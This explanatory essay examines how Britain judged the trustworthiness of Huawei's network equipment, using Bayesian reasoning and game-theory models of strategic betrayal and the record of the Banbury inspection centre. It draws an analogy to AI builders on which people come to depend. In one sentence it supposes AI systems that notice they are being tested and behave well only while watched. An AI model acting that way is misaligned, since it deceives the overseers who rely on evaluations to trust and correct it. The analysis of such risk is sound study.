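# Huawei telecommunications equipment debates as an analogue for trusting a helpful builder

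## What did Huawei offer, and why did buying it become a question of trust?

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks. British operators began buying from it in the mid-2000s because its products were capable and cheap, and for about fifteen years British governments had to judge whether that was safe. The fear was that the Chinese state might one day use the company's position to spy on British communications or cut them off. Britain had a special centre inspect Huawei's products. In January 2020 it allowed the company into parts of its fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, but that July it told operators to remove Huawei's equipment from those networks by 2027. The episode left a long public record of how a government weighs a useful supplier whose future conduct it cannot vouch for, and it may be a precedent for judging AI systems that build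 infrastructure.

### The parts of a network

The masts, antennas and base stations that connect phones to a mobile network make up its radio access network. The core network consists of the central systems that identify users, route their calls and data, and track usage for billing. The transport layer links the two with fibre cables, and with switches and routers that direct the traffic. Fixed broadband has much the same layout, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019), except that a fibre line from the telephone exchange to the home replaces the radio link. That line and the electronics at either end form the fibre access network.

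An intruder could do more harm from some of these parts than from others. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, ranked them for the department's review. It put the central control functions of the core at the top because the availability of the whole network and the confidentiality of its data depend on them. Radio access ranked a step lower, and equipment that only moves data along a fibre ranked lower still because it does not process the content. 5G makes the ranking harder to apply because core functions that once ran on dedicated machines become software on shared computers, and some move from central sites towards the customer. BT, which runs one of Britain's largest networks, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that radio access equipment makes no decisions and merely leads to the core. The committee's report, *The Security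 of 5G* (2020), records that others dispute this.

Such equipment runs on large programs, which the supplier corrects and updates for years after delivery. When a fault appears, the supplier's engineers may log in remotely to find it. Some operators also buy managed services, under which an outside company, often the equipment supplier, runs the network from day to day. All of this gives the supplier's staff access to the network with the operator's approval. The NCSC rated the risk of disruption or data theft through a supplier's administrative access as "high", whoever the supplier was, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport conceded that not every operator could supervise this access properly.

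### How Huawei entered Britain

Ren Zhengfei, a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, founded Huawei in 1987. By 2013 it had more than 150,000 employees and a turnover of around £20bn, and was the world's second-largest supplier of telecoms equipment. These figures come from the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report from a parliamentary inquiry into how the company had become so embedded in British networks.

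In 2003 BT started the 21st Century Network, a £10bn project to rationalise and upgrade its infrastructure, and told government officials that Huawei was interested in the work. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 for transmission and access equipment, including routers, and began installing it in January 2007. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, so ministers had no chance to consider whether Britain should trust Huawei before BT signed. The Cabinet Office first told the committee that the government could not block the deal. It later acknowledged that a 1984 Act gave the government that power, and that officials had known this but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it, including having to compensate BT, were too serious. The committee was "shocked" by how officials had handled the matter.

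Other operators followed, including O2, TalkTalk and Everything Everywhere. By the department's estimate, Huawei supplied about 35% of Britain's 4G radio access in 2018, more than any other company. It also had about 45% of the full-fibre access market, though full fibre then reached only about 8% of households. Some operators relied on Huawei much more heavily than the average. It supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network and about a third of Vodafone's, and Three had reportedly chosen it as the only supplier of its new radio equipment. Vodafone kept Huawei out of its core, while BT had Huawei equipment in its 4G core and was removing it.

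### Why operators chose it

Huawei's low prices were a large part of its appeal. In *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Yap (2019) cited analysts and customers who said Huawei undercut its rivals by some 30%. He attributed part of this advantage to Chinese state support, and estimated that Huawei had access to as much as $75bn of it. About $46bn came from loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, up to $25bn from tax breaks between 2008 and 2018, some $2bn from cheap land and $1.6bn from grants.

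The total evidently includes more than $30bn in credit lines that two state banks opened for Huawei's customers, and an open credit line is not money spent. Huawei told Yap that customers had seldom drawn more than a tenth of the largest line, although one of its deputy chairmen had said in 2011 that the bank concerned had lent them $10bn since 2004. Both statements could be true if early borrowers had repaid. Rivals had state help too. Swedish export authorities had provided some $10bn in credit assistance to the country's technology and telecoms sector. The gap is clearest in grants, where Huawei received 17 times as much as Nokia in the five years to 2018 and Ericsson reported none. Huawei answered that government research subsidies came to less than 0.3% of its revenue, as Converge Digest reported. The cheap loans Yap describes went to customers in developing economies, so they probably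 explain Huawei's rise in those markets better than they explain BT's decision.

British operators got low prices by playing suppliers off against each other, and Huawei could afford to compete. It could spread its costs over a large home market that was partly closed to foreign firms, and it spent more on research than either of its main rivals, though usually less as a share of sales. Some competitors said it also benefited from copying them. Cisco and Motorola both sued Huawei for infringing their intellectual property, and both cases ended in settlements. Even the sceptical Intelligence and Security Committee thought Huawei offered more than low prices. In a July 2019 statement on 5G suppliers, the committee called Huawei "a remarkable company" that had brought "radical innovation and competition" to a sector that might otherwise lack both.

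Cisco, Juniper and others sold core equipment, but in radio access only Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden competed with Huawei at scale in Britain. Mergers between 2006 and 2015 had absorbed Nortel, Alcatel-Lucent and the network businesses of Siemens and Motorola. Samsung sold 5G equipment in South Korea and the United States, but it had no 2G products, and British operators were building 5G on top of their older networks. This meant the new antennas had to work with the 4G equipment on the same mast, which favoured existing suppliers and gave operators with Huawei's 4G stations good reason to buy its 5G equipment.

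### What could Huawei do with the equipment?

The worry about Huawei concerns what its equipment would let it do, whether the Chinese state could compel it to act, and whether the company or the state would want to.

By 2008, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had warned that if a hostile actor exploited Huawei's place in BT's network, the attack would be "very difficult to detect or prevent", and that China could covertly intercept traffic or disrupt it. A spy wants the network to keep working normally, and can gather intelligence in peacetime for as long as nobody notices. Shutting a network down is noticed at once, and the attacker would probably never get a second chance, so this capability is most useful in a war or a severe crisis. Disruption would also do more damage as more services came to rely on 5G. One witness told the Defence Committee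 that people would die if 5G-managed power supplies were lost in very cold weather.

A supplier could bring about either result by building in a backdoor, a deliberately hidden means of access or control. It could also exploit an ordinary programming flaw that it had noticed and left unfixed, or misuse its maintenance access. If the whole country depended on the supplier, it could also pressure the government by threatening to withhold support.

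The NCSC did not think backdoors were the most likely of these. It assessed the risk from Huawei as "moderate", down from "high" because of the inspection arrangements already in place, and judged that an attacker had easier and more effective ways into British networks. Russian hackers had attacked British telecoms networks that contained no Russian equipment by exploiting weaknesses in their design. China could do the same, which is a reason not to treat a ban on Huawei as a cure. A supplier's position could still be useful to an attacker, because a state whose own company supplies the network may not need to break in.

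### Could the Chinese state compel it?

On 27 June 2017 the standing committee of China's legislature adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep it secret. Intelligence bodies may also require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020). British officials inferred that the state could also direct an individual Huawei employee without the company knowing.

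Huawei denied that any of this reached its equipment. It said that Chinese law gives the government no authority to make telecoms firms install backdoors or listening devices, and that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. To support its position, it submitted a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, to the US communications regulator. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, took a slightly different position. The Financial Times reported that he accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

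Specialists disagreed about how much these assurances were worth. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, argued that the duty to take part in intelligence work applies regardless of geographic boundaries and appears in several Chinese security laws. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, wrote a long rebuttal of the firm's opinion, *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019). Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position. Huawei also had the British firm Clifford Chance review the opinion, and Huawei's representatives in Poland cited that review as independent legal advice. Sinopsis pointed out in *Lawfare by proxy* that, under its own disclaimer, the review should not be read as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

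The wording of the statutes, which takes up much of this argument, may matter less in practice than whether Huawei could refuse a request from Chinese intelligence and have a court uphold the refusal. A narrow reading of Article 7 helps the company only if it could. Most states can direct companies for reasons of national security, as the British government acknowledged in its own review, but they differ in the rule of law and in how such orders are overseen. The British warnings also came nine years before the law, so the statute strengthened an existing suspicion.

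### Would anyone want to?

The Chinese state and Huawei might want different things. The NCSC (2020) judged that the state had carried out cyber attacks against Britain and would continue to. In December 2018, Britain and its allies attributed one campaign, aimed at intellectual property and commercial data in Europe, Asia and the United States, to a group acting for the Chinese Ministry of State Security. This is good evidence that China is willing to spy, but weaker evidence that it would cause disruption, because peacetime trade does not normally give it a reason to.

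Huawei had strong commercial reasons to refuse improper requests from the Chinese state. One of its senior vice-presidents told a US congressional committee in 2012 that improper behaviour "would strike a fatal blow to the company's business operations". The company also denied direct links with the Chinese government or military and said its employees owned 98.6% of it. The Intelligence and Security Committee found Huawei's finances unclear and its denial surprising, since close links between business and the state are normal in China. But if the state could overrule Huawei, the company's own wish to refuse would give buyers little assurance.

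Huawei's security officers Purdy, Yordanov and Kler (2020) objected in *Don't Trust Anyone* that the country of a supplier's headquarters is a poor guide to the safety of its products. Their best example was Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. For decades it supplied compromised devices to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. The example supports their point about nationality, but it is awkward for Huawei because it also shows that intelligence services will go to great lengths to control a supplier that foreign governments rely on, and that the customers may not find out for a generation.

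A similar problem may arise with AI. An AI builder, meaning an AI system that designs, writes or constructs infrastructure that people will depend on, could offer factories, networks and software that are better or cheaper than the alternatives. People may accept them for that reason, much as BT accepted Huawei's routers. *America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026) already compares AI with the Huawei affair, but it warns that inexpensive Chinese AI models will win world markets as inexpensive Chinese network equipment did. The harder question is what an AI builder from any country would do once people could no longer manage without what it had built.

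## Why can good conduct fail to show that a supplier is trustworthy?

Huawei often answered its critics by pointing to its record. In 2014 Huawei spokesman Scott Sykes told reporters that nobody had ever proved Chinese espionage through the company's equipment (The Register, *Spy back doors?*, 2014). In February 2019 Ryan Ding, who ran Huawei's business with network operators, wrote to the British Parliament that the governments accusing it had "never substantiated these allegations with solid evidence". He also cited the lasting trust of customers around the world (The Register, *Huawei pens open letter to UK Parliament*, 2019).

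Buyers are usually right to treat a long clean record as a reason for trust, but its value as evidence depends on whether a supplier that intended harm would have built up the same record.

### How much is a clean record worth?

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. Suppose a buyer starts with a 70% belief that a supplier is trustworthy. The other 30% is the chance that it is hostile, meaning that it would betray its customers if that paid. The buyer also has to estimate how probable a clean record would be from a trustworthy supplier, and how probable from a hostile one. The rule is then

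P(trustworthy | clean) = P(clean | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(clean)

where the bar means "given" and P(clean) is the overall chance of a clean record from a supplier of either kind.

Suppose that of 1,000 suppliers, 700 are trustworthy and 300 are hostile. An honest company can have an accident that looks like sabotage, so assume that 98% of the trustworthy suppliers, or 686, have a clean record. If the hostile suppliers are careful, perhaps 95% of them, or 285, have one too. About 71% of the 971 suppliers with clean records are then trustworthy, so the buyer learns almost nothing from a clean record. If the hostile suppliers are careless and only 30% of them, or 90, have a clean record, seeing one raises the buyer's confidence from 70% to about 88%.

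A supplier's good record is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that a hostile supplier would have behaved differently. The same record can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how the buyer expects a hostile supplier to behave. A supplier that can tell when it is being inspected would pass whether or not it was hostile, and the same worry applies to AI systems that notice they are being tested.

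More years of good service do not necessarily help. If each of fifteen years were a separate test, with the same 98% and 95% chances each time, confidence in the supplier would rise from 70% to about 79%. But a supplier that is waiting for a war behaves well in every peaceful year for the same reason, so the later years add hardly any evidence beyond the first.

In practice, a buyer does not know which sort of hostile supplier it might be facing. Suppose the 30% chance that the supplier is hostile is split evenly between a careless kind and a careful kind, which behaves well until it would gain more from betrayal than from continued trust. After a clean record, the chance that the supplier is trustworthy rises from 70% to about 79%, and the chance that it is hostile and careless falls from 15% to 5%. The chance that it is hostile and careful rises slightly, from 15% to 16%, so most of the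 remaining danger comes from this kind of supplier.

*Five Jeez*, a short article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, applied this reasoning to Huawei. Nobody had found a deliberate backdoor in its routers, but this might only mean that the conditions in which China would use one, such as a move by Taiwan towards independence, had not yet arisen. The argument is weak in that no amount of service without incident could refute it, and it is not evidence that Huawei was hostile. If a clean record is uninformative, it leaves the buyer's initial belief unchanged, and the buyer has to justify that belief on other grounds, such as the supplier's ownership, the laws it must obey and the behaviour of its home state.

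### When does betrayal pay?

Game theorists have studied the same problem from the hostile party's side. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision-maker who must repeatedly rely on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants the same outcomes, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The rounds differ in importance. In each one, the adviser makes a factual claim, and the decision-maker acts on it and then learns whether it was true.

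The adviser can earn credibility only by being useful, and an enemy can be as useful as a friend. An enemy therefore does well to report accurately while little is at stake and to lie once a round matters enough. The lie exposes him, so he has to choose the occasion with care. In its simplest form, his decision is to betray when

G > δV

where G is what he gains by betraying now instead of serving as usual, and V is the value, from the next round onwards, of still being trusted. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight he puts on the next round compared with this one. If trust brings a profit of 10 a year indefinitely and δ is 0.9, V is 100 and δV is 90. A betrayal that gains 50 does not pay, and one that gains 120 does. V also includes the chance of a better opportunity to betray later, so an enemy who serves well for years may be giving up very little.

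*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) uses a small example to show what the other side can learn from such service. A board fills a post in each of five periods. A safe candidate always yields the board 0.5 per period. An abler candidate yields 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the one it dislikes. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. If it were hiring for only one period, it would choose the safe candidate.

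Over five periods, the board hires the abler candidate, and for the first three he follows its preferred policy whatever he privately wants. Trustworthy and hostile candidates act alike in those periods, so the board's estimate of the probability that he is trustworthy stays at one third. In the fourth period a hostile candidate behaves well only half the time, so good conduct is some evidence that he is trustworthy and raises the estimate to one half. If the board hires him again in the fifth period and he is hostile, he follows the policy he has wanted from the start.

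The board still gains from choosing the abler man, even though he is probably hostile. On these numbers it can expect about 4.2 over the five periods, against 2.5 from the safe candidate. Taking a useful supplier of doubtful loyalty can be sensible, but here that depends on betrayal doing little harm, since a bad period leaves the board only 0.5 worse off than a period with the safe candidate.

*Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) gives the general cutoff. A buyer who gains b from good service and loses c from betrayal should trust only when the chance of good service is at least c/(b + c). If the loss is nine times the gain, the buyer needs 90% confidence, more than the 88% that a clean record justified even against careless enemies. The loss of a national phone network in a war could plausibly be far more than nine times the savings from cheap equipment.

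### Waiting for the right occasion

A hidden means of attack that works only once is worth saving. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treated double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as versions of one problem, in which the owner must either use the secret now and risk exposing it or keep it for something more important. He inferred that better observation may create more opportunities for deception. This is presumably because an opponent who sees more good behaviour has more reason to relax.

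Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to flaws in computer systems. They describe a means of attack by its stealth, S, which is the chance that it survives being used, and its persistence, P, the chance that it survives a year unused. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner picks a threshold below which it will hold back. If q is the chance that a given year's stakes reach the threshold, and A is the average gain when they do, the asset is worth

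qA ÷ [(1 − δP) + qδ(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes this largest. Axelrod and Iliev set δ at 0.9, made stakes of 1 to 6 equally likely and assumed that use halves the chance of survival. An asset with only a 10% chance of lasting the year is then worth using at once, however low the stakes. One that is certain to last if left alone is worth keeping for stakes of 4 or more.

It pays to wait longer before using the asset when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the stakes double at each step from 1 to 32, and the asset is certain to last until it is used and certain to be lost once it is, then under the same formula it is best to wait for stakes of 32.

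The ability to shut down a foreign network fits this last case closely. Operators would notice a shutdown at once, so its stealth is close to zero. Its persistence is probably high, because a supplier that issues the updates can renew its own access for as long as the contract runs. Even flaws found by outsiders can stay secret for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The occasions that would justify a shutdown are rare and the stakes enormous, as in the Council on Foreign Relations article's example of a looming war with the United States over Taiwan.

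Covert listening is very stealthy, and in this model high stealth lowers the threshold for use, so a hostile supplier would have reason to start spying early and keep at it. Its record could then look clean because nobody had noticed the spying, whereas a clean record on shutdown would mean only that no shutdown had happened yet.

### How dependence changes the calculation

Growing dependence on a supplier changes both sides of Sobel's comparison. The supplier gains more from betrayal, because it can do more damage with a third of a country's base stations than with a few routers. It may also face a smaller penalty, because the buyer can no longer leave quickly. Even after Britain ordered Huawei's removal, operators would still need the company's spare parts and software fixes for years. In the earlier example, dependence might raise the gain from 50 to 120 and cut the loss from 90 to 60,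 so betrayal would become profitable.

A supplier with more business in a country also has more future profit to lose by betraying it, and in ordinary times this may well outweigh the gain from betrayal. But a war would probably end the trade whatever the supplier did, so staying trusted would be worth almost nothing at the time when the supplier could gain most from betrayal.

A hostile supplier has good reason to wait before doing harm while its market share is still growing, because its position will be more useful to it later. The buyer decides how far to rely on the supplier during this same period. BT and the other British operators gained their experience of Huawei while Britain and China were at peace and the company was winning contracts, so even a hostile supplier would have provided good service.

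### What can make conduct informative?

The conclusion so far depends on a hostile supplier having one large opportunity to wait for. If it faces smaller temptations all the time, it has to give up gains to hold back, so good conduct is better evidence that a supplier is trustworthy. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a spy who may or may not have gained the ability to listen to a target. If the spy is listening, it "bides its time". Each round in which the spy does not act makes the target less suspicious and more open, which makes acting on the information more tempting.

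But the prize in the model is the same size in every round, so the spy is never certain to hold back. If it were, the target would speak freely and the spy would want to strike at once. The target can therefore be somewhat reassured when no strike comes. If its initial suspicion is 30%, and the loss from being cautious is a tenth of the most it could lose, one round without a strike lowers its suspicion to 22% or less. In the example of the careful hostile supplier, suspicion fell only from 30% to 29%.

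Other models of repeated deception also predict bad spells as well as good ones, which a buyer who watches for long enough should see. In *Dynamic Deception* (2016), an informed player whom others can observe only imperfectly is tempted to use up his advantage gradually until it is gone. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy of building trust up to a threshold, exploiting it until it falls below a lower one, and then rebuilding it. Pei found that a similar alternation is most profitable for a seller when buyers do not know how much honest effort costs it.

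How much this helps Huawei depends on how visible any misconduct would have been. The company had many customers over many years, and, disputed allegations aside, nobody publicly proved that it had turned equipment against them. This is fair evidence against a greedy or clumsy spy, but weaker evidence against a discreet one. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) helps explain why. It extends Sobel's model to financial advisers whose private information is unreliable, and finds that opportunists can mislead the market repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out, because honest advisers are sometimes wrong too. Similarly, network software has accidental flaws, and an engineer who finds a flaw usually cannot tell whether somebody left it there on purpose.

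In *Huawei*, an analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (2022), Colin Hawes called the espionage claims against the company vague and poorly substantiated. He still thought that banning its equipment from 5G "may be prudent", although he considered a ban a distraction from the wider weakness of network encryption. These two judgments are compatible because the case for a ban can rest on what a supplier might do in a future crisis.

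Commitments can also distinguish honest suppliers from hostile ones, if hostile suppliers would have to give up more to make them. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that a promise becomes more credible when the person making it gives up some freedom of action or changes what he would later gain by breaking it. Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, told reporters that if the Chinese government demanded a backdoor, the company would "not execute that request" (TechRadar, *Huawei says it won't be bullied into creating backdoors for Chinese government*). A hostile company would have said the same, so the statement is almost no evidence that Huawei is trustworthy.

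Besides making promises, Huawei paid for the British centre that inspected its products. Such openness would be risky for a supplier that had already hidden something in its code, but much less risky for one that planned to add it later through an update. Giving up remote access to customers' networks would have been a stronger commitment, because it removes a means of attack whatever the supplier's intentions. However, operators would have had to do more of the maintenance themselves.

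Customers can enforce good behaviour if they can leave. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, recall that when an executive at the investment bank First Boston broke a promise of high bonuses in the early 1990s, many key staff left for its rival Merrill Lynch. They had another employer to go to and could leave at once. A British operator dissatisfied with Huawei had few other suppliers to choose from and could not switch quickly. Vodafone, which relied on Huawei less than BT did, could have threatened to leave more credibly. Keeping a second supplier in the network limits the damage of a betrayal and also makes leaving quicker, so a supplier would lose more by betraying the operator.

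### Would betrayal have been commercial suicide?

Huawei defended itself mainly by pointing to its continuing need for customers. Sykes said in 2014 that if anyone proved espionage through its equipment, the company "would lose 65 per cent of our business overnight", which he called corporate suicide. The 65 per cent was presumably the share it earned outside China. Ding made a similar argument to Parliament in 2019.

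Theory supports the argument. In the trust game that Pei analysed, every seller would gain in the short run by cheating. A seller that cheats earns 1 once, and nothing afterwards if buyers then abandon it for good. One that always delivers earns 1 − θ in every period, where θ is the cost of honest effort. Delivering earns at least as much overall whenever the discount factor δ is at least θ, so a seller that cares enough about the future will deliver however little it cares about its customers. Similarly, Salonen and Wiberg argued that an attractive enough salary can keep a capable revolutionary quiet for a very long time, "although their ideology remains unchanged".

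This suggests that a buyer does not always need to know a supplier's motives. If the incentives are strong and lasting, a hostile supplier may serve as well as a friendly one. Hawes's work partly supports the view that Huawei is driven by profit. He describes a company run by its senior managers and argues that private Chinese firms have largely put their Communist Party committees to commercial use.

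However, Sykes was describing what would happen if espionage were *proved*. If a covert operation had a one-in-twenty chance of being proved, and proof would lose the company 65% of its business, the expected loss would be a little over 3%. A state that badly wanted the information might accept that.

It also matters who weighs the gain against the loss. If the Chinese state can compel Huawei, the state decides, and it would benefit while Huawei bore the commercial loss. China would not sacrifice the company lightly, but it could rationally do so in a war. An employee working for Chinese intelligence might hardly consider the company's sales. Schneier's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* quotes a Chinese technology executive named Wan, who recalled state intelligence sending people to be treated "like regular employees". Wan could not say what had happened at Huawei, then a small firm in distant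 Shenzhen, but was certain that it could not have escaped similar demands. This is one man's inference, and it shows only that such placements were a known practice.

The commercial-suicide argument is therefore fairly persuasive about reckless spying in peacetime, when the possible gains are modest and Huawei has large foreign sales to protect. It offers little reassurance about a wartime shutdown, because Huawei would be losing those sales anyway. Excluding a supplier also weakens the argument. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, the hostile candidate misbehaves in the last period because he has no future left to protect. A government that sets a date for removing a supplier creates a similar last period while the equipment is still running. Huawei still had customers in other countries after July 2020, however, so it kept some reason to behave well in Britain until the equipment was gone.

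## What did Britain's evaluation centre do, and what did it find?

A clean record reveals little about a supplier that might be waiting for a crisis, but specialists can also inspect its products. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, while GCHQ, and later the NCSC, directed its technical work. The staff studied the source code of Huawei's products, the human-readable form of their software, and tested the equipment for weaknesses. Over the next ten years they found many hundreds of flaws. The NCSC attributed these to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

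### Huawei's employees inspecting Huawei's products

BT had its own security terms with Huawei from the start of their contract in 2005. After other operators began buying from the company, the government suggested a centre that could give them similar protection. The Cabinet Office told the Intelligence and Security Committee that the aim was to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to about that of using an established manufacturer's. Officials also relied on operators to design their networks to make the equipment hard for an intruder to exploit, and GCHQ did its own technical work to check the centre's findings.

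Huawei paid the inspectors, but in 2013 all 22 were British and needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Their director, a former deputy director at GCHQ, controlled the centre's budget and hiring.

Until it asked, the committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre and Huawei only funded it. It called the real set-up a "self-policing arrangement" and doubted that this could provide enough assurance. Only three of the five operators that used Huawei's products used the centre. Huawei did not begin to release all the kinds of code that the inspectors needed until March 2012, seven years after BT signed its contract.

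GCHQ answered that Huawei employees could see the company's internal database of defects, which outsiders almost never could, and had more influence over its engineers than outsiders did. The committee accepted that this might raise engineering standards, but it saw no added protection against "vulnerabilities deliberately created for malicious purposes", which were the original reason for worrying about Huawei.

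Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, rejected this in a review for the prime minister, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of companies that contributed to its products, and Darroch thought these would complicate access for anyone Huawei did not employ. He also worried that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. Instead, he gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and recommended an Oversight Board to check the centre's independence and competence every year.

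The board first met in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and its members included civil servants, security chiefs from BT and Vodafone, and several Huawei executives. One of those executives, Ryan Ding, was deputy chair by 2019 and wrote to Parliament that year to defend the company's record. The members unanimously agreed each report from 2018 to 2021, so Huawei's own executives endorsed the criticisms in those reports. This makes the criticisms hard to dismiss as politically motivated.

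### What the auditors checked

Every year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. They looked at its budget, staffing, purchasing, choice of work and reporting, and at whether Huawei cooperated. From 2015 to 2020 they found only small faults. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) lists some of them. During 2019 Huawei was late with five of the 30 pieces of hardware the centre requested and with three of the 27 software deliveries. Three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators, and the centre changed its computer system to prevent this.

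The board agreed that the auditors would not assess the quality of the technical work or check who could enter the building or use its computers. The NCSC partly filled these gaps by reviewing the centre's competence each year, and it described the analysts as world-class. Government security teams also approved the centre's new building in 2018. The board also agreed that the auditors would not judge whether it was sensible for a supplier to own its inspector. The committee had questioned this arrangement in 2013, but the yearly checks did not cover it.

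Good audits showed that Huawei was not controlling the inspectors through their budget or careers, but could not show that the inspectors would notice sabotage. The centre's independence also still depended on Huawei's cooperation. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board disclosed that "a contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board gave no details, but insisted that no contract should do this. Huawei had also let the centre director's letter of delegated authority lapse in December 2020, and later renewed it.

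### How an evaluation worked

The centre could not examine everything at once, so each year it agreed a programme with the NCSC and the operators, who ranked types of equipment by how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could reach it. They also took account of a supplier's market share, and so rated radio access equipment a large risk. The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. The centre then asked Huawei to supply the hardware within 12 weeks and the source code within 30 days.

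According to the board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), most of the centre's work consisted of product evaluations, in which staff tested a piece of equipment by itself. They checked how it handled unexpected messages on its external connections and whether it had the security settings that Huawei claimed. They also ran software that searches source code for common mistakes, along with tools that the centre had written for Huawei's technology. This work was fairly mechanical, and suited low-risk equipment and minor updates to products that the centre already knew.

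For a solution evaluation, the staff built a copy of part of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where they could. They listed likely weak points based on faults they had found earlier, including faults in other products that shared the same code. Then they attacked those points and changed their plan as they learned more. This could reveal dangers that arose only from how an operator had connected its equipment, but it took much longer than a product evaluation. In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four solution evaluations.

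From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had protected themselves, and it did so in 2019. The delay was a sensible precaution with a distrusted supplier, although Huawei eventually had to know about a flaw to repair it.

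The operators then decided what to do, and neither the centre nor the board could stop them from buying or installing anything. One operator installed a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to upgrade to a version that the centre could examine. In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board noted that the operator had still not upgraded.

The centre did all this with a small staff. By the end of 2019 it had 39 people and a budget for about 40. It struggled to recruit, partly because few people had both the technical skills and a background that would pass security vetting. Between April and December 2015 it gained only eight recruits from 359 applications. In 2017 it removed three recruits who had started work under escort and then failed the vetting.

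### Did the inspectors have the right code?

Before network equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, which people can hardly read. Reading the source code is therefore useful only if that code produced the binary in the network. If Huawei had sent one version to Banbury and built its products from another, the inspectors could have approved code that no British operator used.

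Binary equivalence means that the source code the inspectors examine matches the software on the equipment. To check this, the centre uses Huawei's source code and build tools to build its own binary, then compares it with the one that Huawei's developers in China released to customers. The two binaries need not be identical, since a compiler may, for instance, insert the time at which it ran, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences. A match means that what the inspectors learn from the source code applies to the equipment. It does not mean that the code is safe or well written, as the board pointed out in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

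The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The Huawei team that prepared code for Banbury had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. That is a plausible commercial reason, but the inspectors could not confirm it for about six years because they did not have the rest of the code. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply the full code. It sent everything again during 2017, ahead of the agreed deadline, and every new package contained more code than the old one.

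Even with the full code, the inspectors could not reproduce Huawei's binaries. The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to examine four products from different parts of its range, and Huawei found the same problem in all of them. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the centre achieved a repeatable build of one product, which serves broadband lines, in time for the 2018 report. At first, no operator could install the new version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have.

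The NCSC asked the centre to find out what was wrong, and the centre found that Huawei had poor control over how it built its software. The computers it used to assemble its products still held code and other remnants from earlier jobs. Some of its compilers were long out of date and could produce different results from the same source code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The Oversight Board concluded that Huawei had a limited understanding of what was in any given version of its products. The Board also questioned whether there was any point in continuing with binary equivalence until the company had rebuilt the whole process.

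Huawei did better in 2019. By the end of that year the centre had verified eight builds, and Huawei had promised binary equivalence for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. However, the NCSC still regarded this as a special project for Britain and doubted that it would last. The centre carried out 42 product evaluations in 2019, so for most of the products it studied, probably nobody had yet shown that the code inspected in Banbury was the code running in the network.

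### What the inspectors found

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators, and in 2019 it reported significantly more. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few particularly bad components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. Some of the flaws were elementary, such as default passwords and weak encryption. But the NCSC was more worried about how Huawei managed its software than about any single flaw, because it made new flaws likely and old ones hard to remove.

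OpenSSL is a free, widely used library of code for encrypting connections. It handles data from strangers, so manufacturers need to install each new security fix promptly. In one version of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, the centre found 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. An engineer might have had to find and correct a single flaw in hundreds of places.

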